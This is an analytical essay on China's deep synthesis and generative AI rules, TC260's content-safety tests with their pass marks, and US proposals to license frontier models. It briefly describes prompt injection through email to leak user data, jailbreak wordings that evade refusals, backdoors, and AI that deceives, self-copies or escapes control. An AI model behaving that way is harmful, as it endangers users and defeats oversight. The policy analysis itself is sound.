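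### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television series, and the video went viral in China. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC responded in November with a rule on online audio and video that required labels on false material made with deep learning. A month later it issued a rule on online content in general, which required platforms to respect users' right to make choices but didn't explain how. Sheehan regards both rules as crude early versions of those that followed.

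Most of the drafting of those later rules happened in private, and Sheehan reconstructed it from official texts, state media and conversations with advisers. The CAC knew a lot about online content but less about AI. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance, led in practice by a government think tank, to set up a technical committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee held workshops with academics and the large platforms, wrote a pledge of good conduct for companies, and collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put both subjects on a long list of things to regulate over the next five years.

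One of the CAC's bureaus then wrote the text. The authorities may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule, and they sometimes ask an expert to draft a section. The draft goes first to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes it for comment, revises it, sends it to the ministries again and issues the final version, often with other agencies as co-signatories. Xi Jinping sets broad priorities for AI policy but does not appear to have managed these rules personally.

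The consultation changed the rules. When the market regulator became a co-signatory of the recommendation rule, the final text gained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, most likely at that agency's request. DigiChina also notes that the final text added a protection for older users and dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". The published texts don't show who wanted that ban removed or why, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn from the change.

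Companies had influence too. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games and film business, had reason to fear that a crackdown on deepfakes would stifle AI-made entertainment. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Chinese state media had never used the phrase before, but by January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft. The CAC's definition may have been broader than Tencent wanted, because it also covered the many harmless uses described in Tencent's report. Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters, or whether they had already planned to write a broad definition.

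### What the deep synthesis rule added

The final text, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), applies to online services that use deep learning, virtual reality and similar technologies to create or edit content. Providers must check users' real identities, review what users enter and what the software produces, and act against false information. They must add an unobtrusive mark to everything users make, and also a noticeable label where the result might mislead people, as with a cloned voice or a swapped face. Nobody may remove these labels. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must remind users to notify the person concerned and get consent.

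The CAC shares enforcement with the industry and police ministries. Its draft included the same fine as the recommendation rule, up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version has no fines of its own. It leaves punishment to other laws, with heavier penalties when violations have serious consequences. Officials can also make a risky service stop updating its content or signing up users. App stores must check that a service has completed its filing and security assessment, and must act against services that break the rules, removing them if necessary.

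The CAC took much of the deep synthesis rule from the recommendation rule, including the registry, the test of influence over public opinion and the ban on fake news. The recommendation rule had already required platforms to stop spreading AI-generated material until it had a label, and the deep synthesis rule specified which services must label what. In a note accompanying the draft, reproduced in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), the CAC said it was building on the recommendation rule and the two rules of 2019, and needed to set out the technology's uses and companies' duties in more detail.

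The new rule also extended regulation closer to the developer. The final text has a separate category for "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology to providers. They must keep their training data secure, check their algorithms regularly and file with the registry. A company that supplies a voice-cloning model to ten apps therefore has these duties even if it never deals with the apps' users.

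Suppliers must also assess the security of certain tools, including those that generate faces, voices, or other material that might affect national security or the nation's image. Officials wrote this requirement with convincing fakes in mind, and a company that followed it carefully might never test for anything else. Officials could perhaps interpret "national security" broadly enough to cover a model that explains how to make a weapon.

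### Who reviews whom

Of the four experimentalist steps, China's regulators were best at the last, revision. They learned from two rough rules issued in 2019 and replaced vague duties with more exact ones. They also partly took the first step, agreeing on goals with outside groups, since journalists and sociologists got worker protection into a rule about news feeds. But the main goal, party control over what people read, was never provisional, and "positive energy" is hard to measure. Meituan's choice of the longest of four estimates suggests that companies had some freedom over how to comply.

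The third step, peer review, is largely missing. Companies report to the CAC, and other ministries comment on the CAC's drafts, but China has no equivalent of the American nuclear industry's inspectors, who worked at one plant and judged another. Meituan's engineers, for example, do not have to defend their delivery times to Ele.me's engineers. The public filings contain too little detail for rivals or scholars to compare the companies' practices on their own.

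China's long tradition of local policy trials may not fill this gap. Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, called it "experimentation under hierarchy", a pattern in which central and local governments interact to produce new policies. During the economic reforms, local trials helped to redefine basic national policy, even against strong political opposition, so local officials could sometimes change the centre's aims as well as its methods. Heilmann found that the trials worked in sectors where political elites could gain from new kinds of business, but largely failed to provide social goods, which needed active supervision by society and strict enforcement from the centre.

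Protection for delivery riders looks like one of those social goods. Police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes. In early 2021, shortly after a rider's self-immolation over unpaid wages, the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. Riders know better than anyone whether the algorithms have become less dangerous, but they took a serious risk if they organised to complain.

More recent research suggests that the central government now directs local trials more closely. Tsai and Lin's *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"* describes how, under Xi, the central authorities first publish a document on a reform, and local governments then make policies that follow its direction and report back on their experience. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* examines two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment and argues that pressure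 from above has turned experimentation from a choice into an obligation.

Shenzhen and Shanghai each passed AI regulations in 2022. Shenzhen's, adopted on 30 August, was China's first local regulation devoted to developing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub*. It encourages government agencies to adopt AI early and provides for an ethics committee to write safety guidelines. Shanghai passed its regulation on 22 September. China Daily's *Shanghai rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) reported that the city planned to supervise AI by graded categories and to try "sandbox" supervision, a flexible form of oversight for new technology. City departments could also draw up lists of minor infractions to treat leniently. In Invest in China's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI*, Shanghai lawyer Weng Guanxing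 defended this leniency by comparing AI to scientific research, which advances by making mistakes.

These cities were experimenting with how to promote and supervise an industry that the central government already wanted to grow. Shanghai encourages innovation within existing laws, so a city department might forgive a start-up's small mistake but could not exempt a news app from the CAC's content rules. Under the two national rules, local offices help with enforcement but have no formal role in setting the goals.

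Even as tests of method, such trials can mislead. *Policy Experimentation in China*, a study of trials since 1980, found that more than 80 per cent of them favoured economically stronger places. It also found that local politicians put extra resources into making their trials succeed, an effort the rest of the country could not repeat, and that the central government did not fully correct for either problem. Shenzhen and Shanghai are both rich technology centres, so a system of supervision that works there may not work in a poor province with few engineers.

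### The case against vague rules, and for them

These rules give people some protection from companies but none from the state. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan agree with critics who expect China to use them to tighten its control of information. They also point out that some requirements are so vague that regulators can demand almost any change they want. For example, a provider of AI-generated media must "adhere to the correct political direction", but has no reliable way to know in advance what will comply. Sheehan and Du add that the government alone decides what counts as a security risk and does not invite citizens to use the registry to check for bias.

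The defence of vague wording is that it keeps narrow rules from going out of date. Companies can avoid a rule that names one specific technique by switching to another, but officials can apply a broad phrase to a product that did not exist when they wrote it. Sheehan argues that the rushed, untidy look of Chinese rules is often deliberate, because it lets regulators try several interventions and develop the ones that work best.

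The record supports this for some duties. The right to make choices, left unexplained in 2019, became an off switch in the recommendation rule. The loose labelling duty of 2019 became a list of services in the deep synthesis rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later set out separate labelling measures, and cites both rules as part of its legal basis. The political duties did not become more exact in the same way. Platforms had to promote "positive" information in 2019 and "positive energy" in 2022. Regulators clarified the duties they wanted companies to meet by building a particular feature, but left the political wording open to keep discretion over content.

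The deep synthesis rule was worded broadly enough to cover software for question-and-answer dialogue, so it formally applied to services like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five days after the CAC and its partners signed the text. But its drafters had been thinking about deepfakes, and their main remedy was a label. A label can warn people that a face is fake, but it does much less to protect them from a chatbot's false or dangerous answers.

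## China's rules for chatbots and the tests behind them, 2023 to 2025

The deep synthesis rule came out only days before ChatGPT. By 11 April 2023 the CAC had published a draft of another rule for generative AI, which it defined as technology that produces text, images, sound, video or code. The new rule covered almost the same products as the old one. Besides the limits of labels, Sheehan gives two reasons why officials still wanted it: the technology was becoming more general-purpose, and the deep synthesis rule applied only to services provided over the internet, which left out offline software.

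The CAC took comments until 10 May. It and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, on 10 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August.

### How the draft softened

*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (translated by DigiChina, 2023) was much stricter than the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023).

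| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | No explicit exemption (Article 2) | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the public in mainland China (Article 2) |
| Accuracy of answers | Answers must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
| Training data | Providers must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Article 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
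| Security assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch (Article 6) | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, with no mention of timing (Article 17) |
| Forbidden answers | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Article 15) | Providers must act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities (Article 14) |
| Overreliance and addiction | Providers must protect all users (Article 10) | Providers must protect minors (Article 10) |
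| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty (Article 20) | None of its own (Article 21) |

The accuracy duties in the draft were probably impossible to meet, because chatbots sometimes produce plausible but false statements and nobody knew how to prevent this completely. A single factual error could have put a provider in breach. Sun and Zeng report in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that Chinese companies and lawyers also doubted whether anyone could guarantee the accuracy of data collected from the open internet. Under the final text, a provider that makes a serious effort can comply, although officials decide which measures count as effective.

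Dropping the fine mattered less, because officials can still suspend a service or punish its provider under other laws, including criminal law. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, mentions the prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic content the service generated.

Outsiders seem to have influenced the changes. Sun and Zeng describe a proposal by seven Chinese scholars to limit the security assessment to services that really could influence public opinion, and the final text does this. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but the science and industry ministries, which are responsible for promoting AI, also signed the final version, as did the national planning agency. These agencies had different priorities from the CAC, and their influence may explain the softer wording, though the published texts don't show who asked for what.

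The exemption for research and in-house use matters most for frontier models. A laboratory can train a model of any capability, test it and let its own engineers use it without filing anything under the Measures, as long as it offers no service to the mainland public. Sun and Zeng argue that the draft's Chinese wording covered only products for the public, and that a widely used English translation made it look broader. If so, the final text confirmed a limit already in the draft.

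Neither version defines "the public". Sun and Zeng asked whether a chatbot licensed to one company for its own staff counted as offered to the public, and whether an open-weight model that anyone could download did. The final text leaves both questions open.

### From self-assessment to filing number

A provider first has to decide whether its service needs a filing, using the same criterion as for the algorithm registry. A general chatbot open to anyone is an obvious candidate, since people can ask it about politics.

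The provider then assesses the service or hires an outside agency to do so. The standards committee TC260 set out the method in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024). The assessor checks the service against each requirement on training data, the model, safety measures and test materials, records whether it conforms, and attaches evidence. If the provider does the assessment in-house, its legal representative signs the report, along with the managers responsible for the overall assessment and for its legal part.

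A company that misses a requirement can still write its report by explaining the failure, describing how it plans to fix it and concluding that the service meets the requirements "partially". TC260 intended its document as a reference for officials as well as companies, but did not tell officials whether to accept such a report.

Next, the provider files through the CAC's local office. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the documents include the provider's lists of forbidden keywords and its test questions. The national CAC completes the filing. The provider must then display the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page. Apps that call someone else's filed model only have to register with the local office.

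TC260 told providers to update their keywords at least once a week and their test questions at least once a month after launch, and to repeat the assessment after any important change to the model. Under the Measures, inspectors can also ask a provider to explain its training data and how its algorithm works.

A Chinese AI company can write its own test, run it and grade the results before sending them to the regulator. Companies also help shape the testing method. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the 2024 document, and DeepSeek joined them in drafting the national standard that followed. Like the earlier rules, neither text provides for peer review among companies.

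### Pass marks

TC260 built the assessment around a list of 31 risks, ranging from incitement to subversion to the disclosure of trade secrets. Before collecting training data from a source such as a website, a provider checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or unhealthy". It repeats the check after collection. It also compiles at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The main tests have these minimum sizes and pass marks:

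| What the provider tests | Size of question bank | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | None | 10% of all data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
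| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Under the 2024 document, the provider tests the model's answers three times, once with human reviewers, once with keywords and once with software that classifies text.

The test in the last row keeps a chatbot from passing the others by refusing every political question and so rarely saying anything forbidden. For this test, the provider must also write questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes. The authorities want a chatbot to discuss these subjects acceptably instead of avoiding them.

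In April 2025, China turned the document into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect that November. The standard kept the 31 risks and almost all of the numbers, but moved most of them to an appendix of reference methods. The main text retains the 90 per cent pass mark for answers. The test questions must now cover every language and type of content that the service offers. Providers must also check their models for backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let someone trigger unwanted behaviour. The standard also adds duties for models that run on phones and other devices.

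Some requirements became looser. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the national standard lets each provider set the number. A companion standard on data annotation, the labelling of examples for training, originally required 30 per cent of the annotations to concern safety. AI Safety in China reports that the final version cut this to 3 per cent but added a minimum of 200 examples for each risk.

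The standards are officially "recommended", but the newsletter describes them as requirements in practice because providers have to submit the related documents when they file. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, questions how far officials can enforce the stricter provisions when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

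### One chatbot takes the test

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu has trained a general chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. Its staff write 2,000 test questions, the minimum, and draw 1,000 at random. Reviewers find a listed risk in 80 of the answers, a score of 92 per cent, and the two automated checks give similar results. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 per cent, and only nine of the 300 it should answer. Of 4,000 items of training data, 120 contain something forbidden, so 97 per cent are clean. If the larger sample of training data checked by software is also clean enough, the chatbot has passed every numerical test.

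The sample was half of the 2,000 questions the start-up's staff wrote, so the chatbot's score of 92 per cent is probably within about one percentage point of its result for the full bank. But the score doesn't show how the chatbot will respond to real users, who will ask other questions. Some will spend hours looking for wording that gets past the filters.

The pass mark also applies to the average across all the risks. For 14 of the 31 risks, including danger to people's physical or mental health, the provider needs to write only 20 questions on each. If 20 of the 2,000 questions deal with health, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten. The chatbot could give a dangerous answer to all of them and lose only about one percentage point.

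The refusal test has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 questions had 20 about ethnic hatred, a sample of 300 would include about 12. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused the rest would score 96 per cent and pass. The authorities could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each risk, but neither the 2024 document nor the national standard does so.

Passing the tests therefore shows that the company has screened its data and that its safeguards work on most of the questions it thought to ask. It also gives officials the names of managers they can hold responsible. This is useful to a regulator worried mainly about politically embarrassing answers, because a few bad answers in a thousand are tolerable if the company can find and correct them. That failure rate is much less tolerable if one of the bad answers is a working recipe for a nerve agent.

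### The missing capabilities

Of the 31 risks, 18 concern content. Seven of these cover material such as incitement to separatism, pornography and false information, nine cover kinds of discrimination, and two cover wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Another 12 concern the rights of people and companies, including copyright, privacy and reputation. One concerns security, but only content that harms national security or the country's image. None concerns a frontier capability, such as helping to make a weapon or evading human control.

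One could reasonably count discrimination as a matter of rights, which would change the first two totals to nine and 21 and leave the other two at one and zero. Zou and Zhang, scholars of law and of journalism, likewise find that the Measures deal particularly with the safety and security of information content.

Both versions of the requirements contain some security duties outside the list, such as requiring providers to monitor user input for attacks and check open-source code for vulnerabilities. These duties protect the service from hackers, but they don't require anyone to test whether the service would be useful for hacking.

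Even if the Chengdu chatbot could guide a novice through making a biological weapon or write effective malware, the start-up did not have to write any questions about weapons, reach any score or report a result. The 2024 document mentioned these dangers in one sentence, which told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But that sentence was in the fourth chapter, and the assessment covered only chapters five to eight.

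The question bank might still have included a question about weapons. Reviewers should have failed an answer that gave detailed instructions for spreading a disease, since it would probably count as endangering health or national security. That would have raised the chatbot's failures from 80 to 81, and it would still have passed with 91.9 per cent.

The national standard then left the sentence out. According to AI Safety in China, it was already missing from the draft. In September 2024, TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework did name biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but AI Safety in China found few technical measures in it aimed at these risks.

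This is evidence against the idea that revision will eventually extend narrow rules to model-level risks. Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese regulators replaced an unworkable requirement that chatbots' output be true with measurable tests, then added duties for phones and backdoors as those problems became familiar. They also removed the only reference to weapons from the requirements that support the filing. The revisions appear to have followed the regulators' experience, which was extensive with forbidden text but very limited with weapons made with a chatbot's help.

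Open weights create another difficulty because someone who downloads a model can remove the safeguards that a refusal test measures. In May 2025 the legal scholars Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin warned that open models without safeguards could become breeding grounds for misuse. They still proposed exempting some non-profit developers from duties such as registration, provided the developers published enough about their models and released them responsibly.

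### Does a filing amount to a licence?

The text of the Measures distinguishes a filing from a licence. Article 17 requires certain providers to carry out an assessment and complete a filing, while Article 23 covers any permits that other laws require. The draft required providers to submit the assessment before launch. The final text omits this requirement and refers to the 2022 registry procedure, under which companies file after launch.

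*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article about the registry, describes a disagreement between specialists over whether registration works like licensing in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who have observed that many companies now only have to register their assessments with a local CAC office, without obtaining a licence first. Sheehan writes that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing.

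The difference may come partly from the two routes. An app that calls a filed model needs only a local registration, which resembles what Zhang describes. The company behind the model has to complete a national filing. According to Chambers, the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially if they are large or generate illegal content, and app stores have to verify compliance before they list a service. If a company needs a filing number to get into an app store or stay online, the filing is close to a licensing requirement, even if Article 17 calls it something else.

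The requirement also covers the general-purpose models underneath individual products. The 2024 document allowed providers to build on another company's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) only if that model had been filed. So a developer that wanted its model inside Chinese tutoring apps, shopping assistants and games had to file it once for all of them. The national standard dropped this clause, but the simpler local route is still open only to apps that use a filed model.

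China's rule for an application has therefore become, in effect, a licensing requirement for offering a general-purpose model to the public, though not for training one or using it privately. Officials have the power to hold back a model with dangerous capabilities, but the examination consists mostly of questions about content, so they have no set test for deciding when to do so.

Apple's experience suggests how long approval can take. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, received regulatory approval in China only in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as its reported partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Li (2026), in *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration*, described a "prolonged delay". In October 2026, the authorities cleared Alibaba's models for use in the service, but Apple had still not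 launched it in mainland China, nearly two years after its debut elsewhere (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). Apple is an unusual case because it is a foreign company that needed Chinese partners, and the reports don't establish how much of the wait was due to the regulator.

Many other companies have completed the filing process. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services by the end of 2025, 446 of them filed that year. The latest official figures, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), show that 1,245 services had completed a national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally by 31 October. That is 497 new national filings in ten months, more than in all of 2025.

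These figures count only approvals. The notice does not give the number of applications, refusals or withdrawals, or say how long approval took, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate or find out whether officials have ever held back a model because of what it could do.

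## The proposal to license frontier models, 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke their licences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who testified beside him, called for a safety review before AI systems are widely released, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines.

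China's filing process became, in effect, a licensing system for public chatbots, but its tests deal mainly with forbidden content. The American proposals targeted models that might escape human control or help someone make a weapon or attack computer networks.

### Why the rules would start before release

Two months after the hearing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a detailed case for regulating such models. The paper had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. It defined frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition used "could" because many of the rules would have to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous.

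Supporters of licensing argue that someone has to check a model for dangerous abilities before its public release, because such abilities can emerge unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Researchers had reported such jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although some disputed that the jumps were real. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, a model's answers can improve when users tell it to reason step by step or connect it to a search engine. Rules for hospitals or banks assume that a regulator knows who will use a model and why, but the person who exploits a dangerous ability the developer missed may be a criminal whom no sector's regulator supervises.

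A developer that knows about a dangerous ability may still fail to stop people from using it. People find wordings that get past a model's refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send out the user's private data when it reads the message. Many skills also have both good and bad uses. For example, a model that writes persuasive advertisements can also write propaganda. Because safeguards may fail after release, the decision to release a model matters more.

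Models also spread quickly. Training a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found that such imitations fall short of the original. Once copies are circulating, a regulator can't recall them. Thieves could also take a model before its release, which is a reason to regulate development as well.

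The unpredictability of models is also a problem for licensing, because an examiner can miss the same dangerous ability that the developer missed. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment after release, for example every three months. But these later assessments can lead to new restrictions only if the developer still controls the model.

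They did not call for immediate licensing, which they thought might burden developers too much if applied to the models of 2023. They reserved it for cases where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They also discussed voluntary certification and an authority that would punish violations after they occurred.

The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, were less hesitant. In September 2023 they published a short framework for a law, available from Blumenthal's office. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4 (already on sale), or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The framework thus combined a rule for models with a rule for uses. It did not mention a computing threshold.

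Congress did not enact the licensing proposal. In 2025 the same senators introduced a bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with a fine of $1 million for every day a company ran one without government clearance, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). By then Altman was telling senators to keep doing what had worked and avoid a "silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance in 2023. A June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing forbids officials to read it as authority for mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution.

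### An applicant's progress

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, explain that licensing requires more of officials than registration does. A company registers by submitting information that lets the government monitor it, whereas officials must review a license application and decide whether the company may go ahead. No country ran a scheme like the American proposals in 2023 or 2024, but the proposals are detailed enough to trace how a hypothetical company would apply.

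Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion weights and will train it on 70 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹³) = 2.1 × 10²⁶

The total exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶, so the company knows before it starts that it needs a licence.

A company notifies the authority and applies for permission to train a model. At this stage the authority could require the company to protect the weights from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks in advance. The company can train small versions of the model first to predict what the full one will do.

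Training may take months, and developers usually save copies along the way, so the company can test one before training ends. When the model is finished, the company and outside experts test whether it has dangerous capabilities and whether it reliably does what its developer and users intend. The outside experts need enough time and access to imitate a determined user. In this case they find that the model can help design vaccines but also predict which changes would let a virus escape those vaccines.

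The authority then decides whether the company may release the model, and on what terms. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four possible outcomes:

| Finding | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers simple biology questions | Release without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines research as well as a person but has no new ideas | Release with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
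| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps with vaccines and could also help a virus escape them | Release with strict safeguards |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture | No release; secure the model and consider deleting it |

The applicant gets a licence with conditions. It must check who its customers are, limit their ability to retrain the model, watch for misuse and report serious incidents. It must also reassess the risks before any large update. If new evidence shows the model is more dangerous than the examiners thought, the authority can tighten the conditions or withdraw the licence, and the company must be able to take the model offline quickly.

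This procedure would give officials explicit grounds to refuse a model for its capabilities, but it would work only as well as the tests.

### The comparison with medicines

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They concluded that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI poorly.

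One difficulty in approving AI models the way regulators approve drugs is deciding what the product is. The chemical in a tablet stays the same, but developers update their models, and customers retrain them or connect them to other software. A drug trial can estimate how many patients in a thousand will have a side effect, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms people fear from AI. Those harms may also spread beyond the original user. Responsibility for a model is divided among the companies that train it, adapt it and build it into products, whereas one manufacturer usually applies for approval of a drug.

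The comparison works better for the relationship between company and regulator. A drug company knows more about its product than patients or officials do, and mandatory trials force it to produce evidence. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, argues that AI developers have a similar advantage. He adds that developers follow much the same steps from training to release, so a regulator would have obvious points at which to check their work. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other AI rules might overcome some of the difficulties. Iterative regulation could therefore lead to licensing as well as serve as an alternative to it.

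The FDA already licenses narrow AI. Guha and colleagues report that it had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, the first in 1995. The agency has begun to let manufacturers describe future updates in their first application so they don't have to reapply for each one. But this permission does not cover a change of setting or patient population. People constantly use general-purpose models in new settings, so approving updates in advance would do much less to make licensing manageable for a chatbot than for a device that reads X-rays.

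Speed is a further problem. The FDA's median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. The median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months by 2018, though researchers suspect the agency saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. Even ten months is long for AI companies that release several models a year.

### Objections and replies

Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone could write the safety test. Engineers can crash-test a car in ways that resemble real accidents, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what people will use it for. They also ask how large an update must be before the developer has to apply for a license again.

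This argument is strong against certifying a model as safe for every purpose, but weaker against a licence based on tests for a few named capabilities. An examiner can test whether a model gives useful help with a virus without knowing which apps will use the model. In 2023, however, the methods for such tests were immature, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that no robust and comprehensive set existed. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a short version of Guha and colleagues' argument, said that a licensing agency and its standards would take months, if not years, to establish.

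Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggested how regulators could start without finished tests. Regulators would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure, and would closely watch how they did it. They would write more specific rules as they learned which practices worked. This approach is iterative, but it regulates models instead of uses. It assumes that officials can recognise a bad test before they know how to write a good one, which might be hard if only the company's engineers understand the system.

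Guha and colleagues also questioned whether language models were the right target. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students with no scientific training used chatbots that, in an hour, suggested four potential pandemic viruses and explained how someone could make them. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and argued that tighter control of laboratories and their suppliers might do more good. They recalled a similar alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, which was not followed by the feared attacks. Their comparison with Wikipedia was fair for the chatbots of 2023, but by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. The argument for controlling laboratory supplies still holds, and Anderljung and colleagues also wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

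Licences can protect the companies that already hold them. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.1 billion for bringing a new drug to market, which few small firms can pay, and evidence that lobbying by doctors' groups makes states more likely to license health workers. Anderljung and colleagues shared the concern and proposed subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before officials could take jobs in the industry. A high threshold also helps smaller developers, since a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can probably pay for the tests. The industry could still capture the licensing authority, which would depend on a few companies for much of its expertise. OpenAI, which employed some of Anderljung's co-authors and whose chief executive had asked for a licensing agency, would have been among the first applicants.

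A licence might amount to a ban for developers who publish their weights, since they can't take a model back if the authority withdraws permission. Guha and colleagues warned that less openness would mean fewer outsiders finding flaws. Anderljung and colleagues also valued open models, but wanted companies to hold back potentially dangerous ones until they could release them safely. They compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer can often fix a flaw in weeks, while nobody knows how long the world would need to prepare for a model that helps people make viruses.

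Open weights also create a loophole. One company could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and publish it without a licence. A second company could then add 3 × 10²⁵ operations, taking the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal rules for open models at a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold, which would cover many more developers. Foreign open models are even harder to regulate, because a government can forbid a foreign company to sell a service to its citizens but has little chance of stopping them from downloading the weights.

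American law also limits licensing. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they speak. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses the case of Daniel Bernstein, who objected to needing a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that the First Amendment covered his code, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts.

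Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that an approval scheme with proper procedures would survive a challenge. They expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle to licensing. Congress would have to pass a new statute, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such an important power under an old one. The agency would then have to write and revise its rules through procedures that may be too slow for AI.

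### A threshold that ages

The hypothetical applicant needed a licence because training its model took more than 10²⁶ operations. Anderljung and colleagues had offered that threshold as one option. It is simple and objective, and a company can calculate in advance whether its model will exceed it. They also recognised its main weakness, that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

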